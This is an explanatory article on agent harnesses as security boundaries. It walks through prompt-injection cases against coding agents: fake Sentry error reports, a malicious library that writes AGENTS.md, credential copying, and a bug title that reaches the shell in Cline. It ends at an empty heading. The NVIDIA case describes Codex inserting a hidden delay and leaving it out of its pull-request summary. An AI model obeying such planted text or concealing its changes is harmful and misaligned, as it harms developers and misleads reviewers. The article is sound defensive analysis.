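# Agent harnesses as security and transaction boundaries

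## How an agent harness works and what it guards

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file, run a program or send a message by itself. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that can do those things, called the agent harness. The harness builds the text that the model receives, carries out the actions requested in the model's replies, and returns the results. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines it as the layer that mediates between a model and its environment. The harness therefore includes neither the model's weights nor the environment, such as a codebase that the agent is repairing. Harnesses built for programming include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor.

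Because the harness performs the agent's actions, it also has to control which of them may take effect. Three threats make that hard. Text the agent reads can redirect the model, an attack called prompt injection. Malicious or faulty code that the model writes or runs can do damage. The shell, which the agent uses to run commands, can expose credentials for other systems, such as passwords, keys and access tokens.

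### One turn of the loop

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines a "turn" as everything between a message that starts work and the moment the harness gives control back. A turn can contain many steps, each consisting of one model request and the tool runs that follow it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account, shows what happens in one.

Codex first assembles the context, the full text that the model will receive. It contains definitions of the available tools, a description of the file and network limits on Codex's shell, any standing instructions, the current folder and, last, the user's message. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a request for the harness to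 perform a named action with given arguments, such as printing the contents of a README file. Codex runs the call, appends the output to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent loop into five stages, with authorisation as a separate stage between proposal and execution. At this stage, the harness runs the call, blocks it or asks someone whether to allow it. In some configurations, it lets every call through.

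Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, express the cycle in a short notation. The model reads a context *ctx* and proposes (*t*, **a**), a tool *t* with arguments **a**. The harness executes the proposal and appends the resulting observation *o* to form the next context, *ctx* · *o*. Only the pair (*t*, **a**) passes from the model to the machine, so a check on that pair can cover every action the model proposes, although it reveals little about what a program does once started. Tool output matters because *o* becomes part of the input to every later proposal, so a sentence from a file the agent read in its third step can still affect the thirtieth. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, describe this as outside bytes influencing the program's flow of control.

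Some text in the model's context describes limits without enforcing them. For example, Codex tells the model which folders it may write to, but the limit is enforced by the sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system imposes on a program. Bolin adds that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for linking models to outside tools and data, must have their own safeguards.

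### The parts and the trust each deserves

It helps to distinguish the model, the harness, the code the agent runs, the credentials, and the external services. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) make a similar division for the hosting company Vercel. They observe that on a developer's laptop, everything runs in one security context by default, so each part can reach whatever the others can.

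The model can choose what to try next, but it should not decide what it is allowed to do. It also seldom needs to see a secret. As Ubl and Arora point out, an agent can use a tool that queries a database without holding the password.

The harness is in a different position because it acts with the user's privileges and everything else depends on it. Security engineers call such parts the trusted base, meaning that if they fail, the protection fails. The base can be small. *L3M* (2026), the design of a harness with machine-checked proofs about its tool calls, limits its base to a proof checker and compiler, six short C files, the Linux kernel, four ordinary programs such as git, a bundle of certificates and the model provider's service. It treats everything else, from tool results to plugins, as untrusted. A part can be trusted in this sense without being reliable. Joshi scored his own desktop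 harness against a checklist of 30 items and found that 11 held, 14 did not and 5 remained untested. Among other failures, the harness did not hide login files from every tool or read shell commands exactly. He graded only his own product, with no second rater, so the result can't establish a failure rate for harnesses in general, but it shows that a careful author can write the rules down and still fail to meet many of them.

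Generated code is the hardest part to reason about because a program can do anything its language and environment permit. The category should also include existing code that the agent runs. When an agent runs a test suite, for example, the test runner loads the project's modules and their dependencies, much of which strangers may have written. Such code needs access to little beyond the files and network addresses its job requires.

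The risk from credentials depends on which of the other parts can reach them. An outside service will usually act on a request with a valid token, because the token identifies an account but not the reason for the request. Services also send back text, and *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing permission rules for agents, warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. Gertler and colleagues also describe the "rug-pull" attack, in which someone alters a tool after a user has vetted it and the tool remains trusted.

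### Why a tool call is an untrusted request

Bouras and colleagues count three inputs as trusted in a session that a developer starts: the user's request, the system prompt that the developer configured, and the user's private settings. Everything from the repository or a command's output is untrusted, including files that look like instructions. For example, many harnesses automatically load AGENTS.md, a project file that tells the agent how to work in that project, and anyone who can contribute to the repository can edit it.

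A language model receives instructions and data in one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. David C makes the same point for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make it impossible for the database to treat the typed text as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that nobody may ever fully eliminate prompt injection. Role labels and training make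 the model less likely to follow injected instructions, but they do not create a separate channel for data.

This is the reason for Joshi's rule that a model's reply "is a request, not a decision". The rule applies even if the model is not hostile and rarely errs. Suppose the agent proposes to change a line in a file of signing keys. The user may have wanted that. Or, as in a scenario from Bouras and colleagues, a doctored test file may have printed an official-looking notice that a key had changed and the agent should install the new one. The harness receives the same tool name and arguments in both cases, so it cannot tell from the call which text produced it. The permission therefore has to come from somewhere the untrusted text could not have reached. Researchers have documented attacks of this kind against products in daily use.

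### Borrowed authority

A misdirected request does so much harm because of ambient authority, a problem older than language models. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Unix file access works this way. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the system allows it if the account the program runs under has permission. An agent on a laptop runs under its owner's account, so it only has to name a file to read it or a command to run it.

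Ambient authority becomes dangerous when someone else supplies the name of the resource a program acts on. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was in a system directory and had a licence to write files there so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

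Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct when it was written and became wrong only when someone later granted the licence. He concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Patches complicated the rule for opening a file until it needed fourteen logical operators. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a permission that a program must point to when it acts.

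A coding agent fits the pattern closely because its harness holds the user's privileges, while the model supplies the names those privileges act on. In one respect, the agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler, which took one file name from one user at a known point in the program. A programmer could in principle find every such point in the compiler, but an agent's arguments can derive from any sentence in its context. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what the deputy can do, since they cannot count on eliminating its confusion.

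Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for one important harm, the theft of data. It has three parts: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch a secret and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click can count as outside communication, because the address can carry data. The task often makes one of the three unavoidable. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of course slides, notes that an agent reviewing a stranger's code must read untrusted content, so either its access to secrets or its access to the network has to be removed.

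Willison's test covers only theft, so an agent that passes it can still wreck a project. In the signing-key scenario, the planted notice leads the agent to write a key that the attacker already knows, so no secret has to leave the machine during the session. An agent can also follow an instruction to delete files without an outside channel.

### Two kinds of boundary

A security boundary is a point between more trusted and less trusted parts of a system where a mechanism enforces a rule, whatever the less trusted part requests. Anthropic's guide to deploying its agents gives the example of a proxy, a program that relays requests. It runs outside the agent's environment and adds an API key to approved requests. The agent can use the service without seeing the key, so a compromise of its environment doesn't expose the key.

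A transaction boundary is the point at which a task's changes take effect. Until then, someone can discard them all together. The idea comes from databases, where a group of changes either commits as a whole or rolls back. Anthropic's guide describes a simple version for files, in which an overlay filesystem lets the agent write freely and collects its changes in a separate layer. A person can then inspect, apply or discard that layer.

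A security boundary determines whether an action may happen, while a transaction boundary determines when its effects become final. UT Austin's slides show the difference by comparing four controls against the same attack. A comment in a contributed test file instructs AI reviewers to upload the user's private SSH key, the file that proves the user's identity to other machines. Limiting which files the agent can read stops it from opening the key, and limiting which network addresses it can reach stops the upload. A permission prompt shows the command to the user, which helps if the user reads it. A checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the project, doesn't help because restoring files cannot undo the upload.

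The reverse case is just as common in ordinary work. Gertler and colleagues point out that a correctly isolated process can still carry out an unauthorised and destructive operation inside its own workspace. If the agent may write to the project folder, a sandbox that guards everything outside the folder won't stop the agent from emptying it. The saved copy helps in that case. Permission also doesn't guarantee that an action succeeds. In *Agenra*'s design, an authorised call can fail partway with its outcome unknown, and "nothing is rolled back".

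### An invented example: the failing test

The following case is made up, and later sections return to it. A developer who maintains an online shop finds that a test fails because an invoice total is off by one cent. She asks her agent to fix the test and push the result to a branch of the shared repository. The harness runs on her laptop under her own account, with no sandbox. That morning she released a new version of the shop, and her shell still holds the deployment token in an environment variable, a named value that every program started from that shell inherits. The agent makes six tool calls.

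| Tool call | Authority it uses | Where a threat could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the invoice test | Runs programs as the developer, with her files, her network access and the token | Project code and libraries run with all of those rights; whatever they print joins the context |
| 2. Read the rounding module | Reads any file her account can read | A comment from another contributor joins the context |
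| 3. Fetch a library's documentation page | Contacts any outside address | A stranger may have written part of the page; the request itself can carry data out |
| 4. Edit the rounding module | Writes any file her account can write | Planted text can shape the edit; the new code may simply be wrong |
| 5. Run the test again | Same as call 1 | The model's own code runs for the first time, with the token in reach |
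| 6. Commit and push the branch | Runs git, uses her stored SSH key, changes a shared repository | A secret or a backdoor in the commit reaches other people |

No call in the table needs the deployment token, but calls 1, 5 and 6 start programs that inherit it. This is an example of ambient authority, because a unit test gets the power to release software without anyone choosing to grant it.

Suppose the documentation page in call 3 contains a planted paragraph, disguised as a notice from the library's maintainers, with an instruction for AI tools to run a diagnostic. The model may then propose a seventh call, a shell command that sends the contents of the environment to an outside address. The harness receives this as another shell command from the same agent under the same account. The token, the page and the open network supply all three parts of the trifecta. If the command runs and the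 developer notices a minute later, discarding the agent's edits will restore her old rounding module, but the attacker will still have the token, so she has to revoke it at the hosting service.

Harm can occur without an attacker. The model might write a clean-up routine for the test that deletes a folder of real invoices. A snapshot would allow the folder to be restored, but a limit on network addresses would not help. A library might also crash in call 1 and print all its environment variables, including the token, in the error message. The token would then be in the context, go to the model provider with the next request, and remain in any saved transcript.

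The following sections describe six views on where to intervene in this story. Some developers train the model so that the planted paragraph never leads to a seventh call. Others have a person, a fixed rule or a second model examine each action before it runs. Advocates of confinement expect bad code to run sooner or later, and rely on the operating system or a virtual machine to keep the invoice test from reaching the rest of the laptop or an unknown address. A separate service can hold the credentials, so that the shell contains no token to steal. The harness can also set the task's permissions from the developer's request alone, before the agent opens a file or a web page, and refuse anything outside them. Finally, the harness can hold back file changes and outgoing messages until they pass a check at the end of the task.

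## Instructions hidden in tool output

In the shop example, the model receives the developer's request and the planted paragraph as parts of one long text. The harness puts a user tag around the request and a tool output tag around the web page, and whoever wrote the page can't change its tag. The tags are still an unreliable protection, because a model doesn't use them alone to work out who is speaking.

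### How a model tells who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the effect of these tags inside models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags in turn: system, user, tool output, the model's private reasoning and its answer. They then used these passages to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate which tag surrounds a word. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the tag's effect on the activations.

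They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. With the right tags, the probe put the average probability that the model's reasoning was reasoning at 85%. Without any tags, the figure was 83%. The style of the text outweighed its label when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. The probe again gave 85% for reasoning, and only 2% for user text. Injections often put text that sounds like a user's request inside a tool-output tag, and the probe gave such text a 79% to 88% probability of being user text in three models.

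The confusion correlates with successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% of the time where it measured the most. Another of the paper's experiments suggests the link is causal. When injected text that imitated a model's own reasoning was rewritten in a different style with the same argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probe needs a model's activations, so the internal measurements cover only models whose weights are available.

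Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might resist an injection. It may recognise that the text came from a tool, in which case the command's wording shouldn't matter, or it may recognise a familiar kind of attack, in which case an unfamiliar one can get through. When they tested a plain command made to look like the user's, most models complied 0–2% of the time, but gpt-oss-20b complied 26% of the time. They attribute the low rates largely to the models' familiarity with this kind of attack.

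### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

A parameterised query protects a database because the database parses the command before reading the visitor's input. The programmer sends the command with a blank in it, and the input can only fill that blank. A language model has no such earlier stage, and it receives even the role tag in the same sequence as the text the tag labels. David C still recommends marking outside content because doing so makes an attack harder.

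Another difference would remain even if models read every tag correctly. A database never needs to treat a customer's surname as a command, but an agent often has to follow instructions in the material it reads. A developer who says "set up this project" wants the agent to run the commands in the README, and one who says "fix the open errors" wants it to act on error reports. An agent that ignored every instruction in tool output would be useless for both jobs. The agent therefore has to separate the instructions its user would accept from those the user wouldn't, and it can't tell them apart by their grammar.

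### Origin of the indirect attack

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people usually pictured a user typing something that overrode an application's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the text comes from someone other than the user. An application that retrieves web pages or emails puts strangers' writing in front of the model, so an attacker can plant instructions where the application is likely to find them, without accessing the application itself.

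"Not What You've Signed Up For" demonstrates indirect prompt injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications built with GPT-4. From the browser's sidebar, Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open, and text on the page that the user couldn't see still steered the model. The paper gives worked examples but no success rates. Its central comparison is between processing untrusted text and running untrusted code. It also notes that an attacker may only have to state a goal, since the model can work out the steps.

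In 2023, hidden instructions had limited consequences for programmers because a completion engine could only suggest bad code. Today's coding agents can run shell commands, and they read far more text.

### The ways in

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews the literature and categorizes the places where an attacker can put text. The table below lists the main ones for a coding agent. The middle column matters because the harness loads some text for every task, while other text reaches the model only if the agent retrieves it.

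| Entry point | When the text reaches the model | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and Cursor's rules files | Automatically, at the start of a session | Any contributor to the repository, or any program that can write to the folder |
| Tool descriptions | Automatically, with the list of available tools | Whoever publishes the connected tool |
| Skills (packaged instructions for one kind of job) | Usually a short description at the start, and the rest when the agent uses the skill | The skill's author |
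| Documentation and web pages | When the agent opens them | The site's authors, and often the public |
| Source comments, README files and package manifests | When the agent reads the file | Contributors, and the authors of libraries |
| Command output | Each time the agent runs a command | The program, its libraries, and anyone whose text it prints |
| Service responses, such as issues, error reports and tickets | When the agent queries the service | Often anyone at all |

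Text that loads automatically is more useful to an attacker, who doesn't have to guess which file or page the task will lead to. Vaughan (2026), in *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, notes that AGENTS.md files load before the agent begins any work, last for the whole session and count as trusted instructions. Tool descriptions have a similar advantage, because they can be in the agent's context before it has ever used the tool. Maloyan and Namiot describe a demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which the description of a data-fetching tool looked like documentation but also instructed the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and include it in the request.

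With the other entry points, an attacker has to put the text where the agent will find it during ordinary work. That is often easy, since developers regularly ask agents to look at new bugs. The division also depends on the harness's setup. An agent normally looks up an issue on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, but a workflow can paste the issue's title straight into the prompt, as Cline's did.

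### Sentry: an error report with a false remedy

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites that use Sentry include a key in the code they send to visitors' browsers so that the browsers can report crashes. The key is public by design and can be used only to submit reports, not to read them. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) describes what can happen when a coding agent reads those reports.

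Anyone can take the key from a website's source and submit a fake error report. Tenet's researchers added a "Resolution" section to theirs that looked just like Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asked an agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, the program that connects Sentry to agents. The agent treated the section as Sentry's advice and ran an attacker-controlled software package. The package ran with the developer's privileges, so it could access git credentials and the access keys in environment variables.

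Every step in this chain is permitted. Sentry accepts reports from the public, the MCP server returns them to an authorised developer, and the developer has allowed the agent to run commands. The stranger's authorship gets lost because the text arrives in a reply from a service the developer chose to connect. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Such an instruction can help only if the model recognises the data as untrusted.

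The figures on scale need some care because they all come from Tenet, which sells security for AI agents. It counts 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on injected errors in controlled testing. Infosecurity Magazine gives Tenet's success rate as 85% across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. An "exposed" organisation has a valid public key that accepts invented reports, but it may not let an agent read those reports and run commands. The 2,388 figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on victims within Tenet's sample than to an estimate of them. The success rate will also depend on whether the harness requires approval before running a command. The finding that well-known agents can act on injected errors is much firmer than either number.

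Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry agreed that the problem was real but described it as "technically not defensible". It left the underlying design unchanged and only added a filter that blocks one particular string. Sentry is in an awkward position because it can't know which crashes really happened, and a service that stopped accepting reports from browsers would lose much of its purpose. Clearer labels on text from outside might help somewhat, although Ye and colleagues' results give little reason to expect labels to be enough. The Next Web adds that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk.

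### AGENTS.md: a library that writes the agent's instructions

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team. The team wrote a small Go program that printed "Hello, World!" and used a library the team had made malicious, then asked Codex to change the greeting. When Codex built the program, the library ran, detected Codex's environment from an environment variable, and wrote a new AGENTS.md file into the project.

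The file contained instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the start of the program and not to mention it. Codex complied, and also inserted a second injection, a comment addressed to any other AI model that might summarise the change. The summary of the resulting pull request (the proposal to merge the change into the project) left out the delay. The team had turned off the agent's internet access, but this didn't help because the harmful change left the environment through the pull request.

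NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised library and whether reviewers could see the change in the code. On 19 August it concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. A malicious library can already run code wherever the program is built or later used, so its author hardly needs the agent's help to cause a delay.

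The agent mostly makes the attack more flexible and easier to hide. It can fit a harmful change to code that the library's author has never seen and describe the work to reviewers as the change they asked for. NVIDIA made both points to OpenAI, mentioning adaptive attacks and the limits of reviewing code changes manually. The delay was still visible to anyone who read the code.

However, OpenAI's argument depends on how the file got there. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, a report for the security company Backslash, got a similar result without a malicious library. The attacker only had to commit an AGENTS.md file to a repository and wait for someone to copy it. In the test, the file listed a command to run before every task, and the command copied the user's cloud credentials. When the user asked Codex to say hello, Codex described the command as "project-required"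 and ran it before replying.

Two conditions limit that result. Waizman ran Codex in a mode meant for unattended jobs, which doesn't ask the user to approve commands. The sandbox also had no network access by default, so the credentials only reached another folder on the same machine. Waizman says current versions of Codex refuse this command but doubts that the fix covers less direct ones. This version of the attack uses a cloned repository instead of the compromised dependency, a case that OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA doesn't cover.

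### Cline: a bug's title reaches the shell

The third case went beyond a test, at least in part. Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an AI agent based on Claude Code to sort incoming GitHub issues. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) found that anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and that the workflow pasted the issue's title into the agent's prompt. Khan also found that the agent could use a shell, which sorting bug reports doesn't require.

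Khan copied the repository and opened an issue in the copy. The issue's title read like an error message followed by a setup step, which told the agent to install a helper package and then continue sorting the issue. The agent installed the package in every attempt, and during installation the package ran a script that Khan had chosen.

The sorting job had few credentials, but it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Code running in the sorting job could therefore plant files for the publishing job to use. The publishing job had tokens for three software registries. Those tokens could also publish full releases, because the registries granted permission by publisher or package and did not distinguish test versions from final ones. In principle, a stranger who could write a bug title could send software to millions of developers.

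Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. The company removed the workflow only after Khan published the findings on 9 February. It then replaced its credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later.

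Accounts differ on whether the real attacker got in through an issue title. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the actor exploited the same flaw. Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February and calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm it. The injection worked in Khan's copy, and someone misused a real publishing token, but the link between the two is likely but unproven. Khan's first recommendation for the workflow was to remove the agent's access to the shell and its ability to write files, leaving it able to read and use only the few GitHub actions it needed.

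### Orders that look like routine work

The file in NVIDIA's test contained an open claim to outrank the user, which could work because Codex treats project instructions as trusted. The other planted texts were much less overt. Tenet's looked like a suggested fix, Khan's like a missing prerequisite and Waizman's like a house rule. Maloyan and Namiot also describe an attack through a GitHub issue that presented access to private files as necessary for the agent to fix the bug.

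A filter can look for an open command, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases even for open commands, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. Malicious instructions that look like routine steps are harder to filter because legitimate documents contain the same sentences. Many README files tell the reader to install a helper before running the tests, and a filter strict enough to remove that line from an attacker's text would also remove it from good documentation.

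The line is harmful because of who wrote it and what the package does, and neither can be seen from the line itself. In Khan's test, the model could read the install command but had no chance to inspect the script it ran. Code that arrives this way is a separate problem, covered in the section on confinement. A person watching the session is hardly better able to spot the harm. Waizman notes that the injected command could appear in Codex's log, where it looked like ordinary setup.

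### Text that outlasts the session

Injected text can influence an agent after a session closes only through what the agent wrote down. But writing is a large part of an agent's job, and some of what it writes becomes input for the next session.

Greshake and colleagues foresaw one form of this in 2023. An application that saves its conversations for later use can save the injection with them, and if several applications share the store, the injection can spread between them. In coding agents, a project's instruction files can also carry an injection into later sessions. Waizman points out that any process that can write to AGENTS.md can plant text there, including an agent with few privileges that reads untrusted material. A later session with more privileges will then load that text as project policy, even though nobody decided to trust it.

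An injection can also change an agent's settings, and the change can outlast the injected text. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub's Copilot in which planted text recommended changing the editor's settings file as part of a fix. Copilot could edit that file, and the change turned on auto-approve, a setting that runs actions without asking anyone, so any later injection could run commands unseen. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring auto-approve to be turned on by the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports a later claim by Tenet that attackers can leave backdoors in an agent's configuration, memory and tools.

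The shop's developer could have the same problem without losing her token. Suppose the planted paragraph on the documentation page says that projects using this library should add a line to AGENTS.md, and the agent adds it while fixing the rounding error. The edit looks routine, and she pushes it with the other changes. The next morning, the harness loads the planted line as trusted text in her session and her colleagues' sessions, and the project's history shows that the line came from her account.

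## The case for a model that resists such instructions

When the planted paragraph in the shop example leads to a seventh tool call, the harness receives only a shell command. The model's context also includes the developer's request to fix a rounding error and the page's instruction to run a diagnostic. Model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to detect the mismatch between the two and continue with the original task.

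Proponents argue that only the model, not a fixed rule about install commands, can judge what a request means in context. A model that has learned to resist injections also applies that skill to every tool, including newly connected ones that nobody has written rules for. The user doesn't have to configure anything or answer any prompts.

Resistance also prevents some harm that other protections let through. In NVIDIA's test, for example, the delay went out in a pull request that Codex was supposed to make. Limits on files and network addresses don't help when the agent misuses permissions that the task requires. A model that ignored the planted instruction would have prevented the harm.

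### How developers build resistance

To train a model on an order of priority, the developer starts with a ranking of roles, like the one Codex uses for its messages, in which text from tools has no authority of its own. The developer then prepares conversations where lower-ranked text contains an instruction. The model should follow the instruction if it fits the user's request and, if it conflicts, respond as it would have without it. Training adjusts the model's weights to make these responses more likely, and the developer checks the result on new conversations. The method works only as well as the model recognises the rank of each passage, and Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can affect this recognition more than its tag does.

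Adversarial training adds harder examples. Developers collect injections that have worked, or generate them with a program, and train the model to finish the user's task anyway. If the collection is fixed, the model may learn to recognise only the attacks in it. A more demanding version searches for new attacks on the model during training, so the examples change as the model improves.

Marking untrusted text changes the model's input but not its weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes two forms. Spotlighting means setting trusted text apart with special delimiters and telling the model to attend to it. Prompt sandwiching means repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to disregard it. Both add little overhead and work with any model.

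An input classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads tool output before the main model does. Its developer trains it on a mixture of harmless text and known injections. If the classifier flags a passage, the harness can withhold it. A strict setting catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate documentation. (Classifiers that judge the agent's proposed actions belong to the next section.)

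### Screening joined to later checks

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) combines input screening with controls on what the agent does next. Its harness first strips hidden characters and HTML comments from tool output, then searches it for phrases typical of injections. If it finds one, a second model rewrites the passage, keeping the facts and dropping the commands. The harness also labels each passage with its source and trust level.

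When a passage looks suspicious, the harness checks the agent's next action more strictly. Other layers limit which tools the agent may use and save checkpoints of its files and memory. If a later check attributes an action to an injection, the harness blocks the action, restores the last checkpoint and withdraws the riskiest tools until the agent has taken several safe steps.

By default, the rewriting model runs only after the phrase search finds something, so a text that reads like routine setup, such as Khan's bug title, might not be rewritten. An optional setting sends every passage to the rewriting model, which requires more model calls.

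Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks with simulated tools. When the tool output contained an injection, attacks on a basic agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 43.5% of the time without protection, 33.5% with a safety policy in the prompt, and 25.5% with SafeHarness. With the model's reasoning mode on, the prompt policy did as well as SafeHarness, at 33.5% against 34.0%.

These figures are weaker evidence about injection than they seem. Without an attack, the unprotected agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of the tasks that could be judged, slightly more than the 44.6% with poisoned tool output. Many of the tasks ask for something the agent should refuse, such as deleting a system directory, and the reported attack success rate counts any unsafe outcome on an attacked task. SafeHarness lowered the unsafe rate by about 16 percentage points without an attack and 18 with one, so most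 of the gain looks like general caution rather than resistance to injection. The attacks also didn't adapt to the defence. A later section covers the measured effect of an injection filter in a working harness.

### Injection rates in system cards

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time. Anthropic published this comparison of its own model with its rivals, but the benchmark comes from an outside security company, Gray Swan.

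The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Results like this are the best support for the developers' view because they show that resistance can improve a great deal from one model to the next.

Earlier cards show how much the rate depends on the test. VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.6 results by number of attempts and also covers the Opus 4.8 card. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

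| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker, no added safeguards | 1 | 7.03% | VentureBeat |
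| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% | Schneier on Security |

The two coding results are the most instructive for a harness. Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts, yet a later card reports that 7% of single attempts against its successor succeeded. The newer model wasn't necessarily weaker, since the tests may not be comparable, but a zero success rate in one round of testing is a poor guide to the next.

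### The 2026 public competition

Tests by many independent attackers avoid some of these problems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran with several model developers and government institutes in the UK and US. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

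Each of the 41 scenarios had a harmless user task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action for the attacker to cause. The coding scenarios used copies of real open-source projects, with the injection in a comment, configuration file, pull request description or similar place. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also did not mention it in its final message to the user.

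Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. Participants' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 2.5% in coding scenarios and 4.8% in other tool use. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

The concealment requirement makes these rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time and met the requirements for its final message in roughly half of those cases. An agent that mentions stealing a deployment token has still stolen it, so the rate of harmful actions matters more to someone designing a harness.

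Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because real attackers seldom know as much about the conversation as the participants did. That is a reasonable point about knowledge, but the rates also average over beginners and failed experiments. A skilled attacker could do better than the average, and a small number of participants contributed a disproportionate share of the successes.

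Attacks also carried over between models. Attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template needed only small changes to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect the cause is a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. Training against one model's known failures may not remove that weakness.

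The models in that round date from 2025. The developer Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the competition has continued in several rounds up to August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a public bounty for injections against production agent harnesses, which should give a better picture of the complete systems people use.

### What repetition does to a low rate

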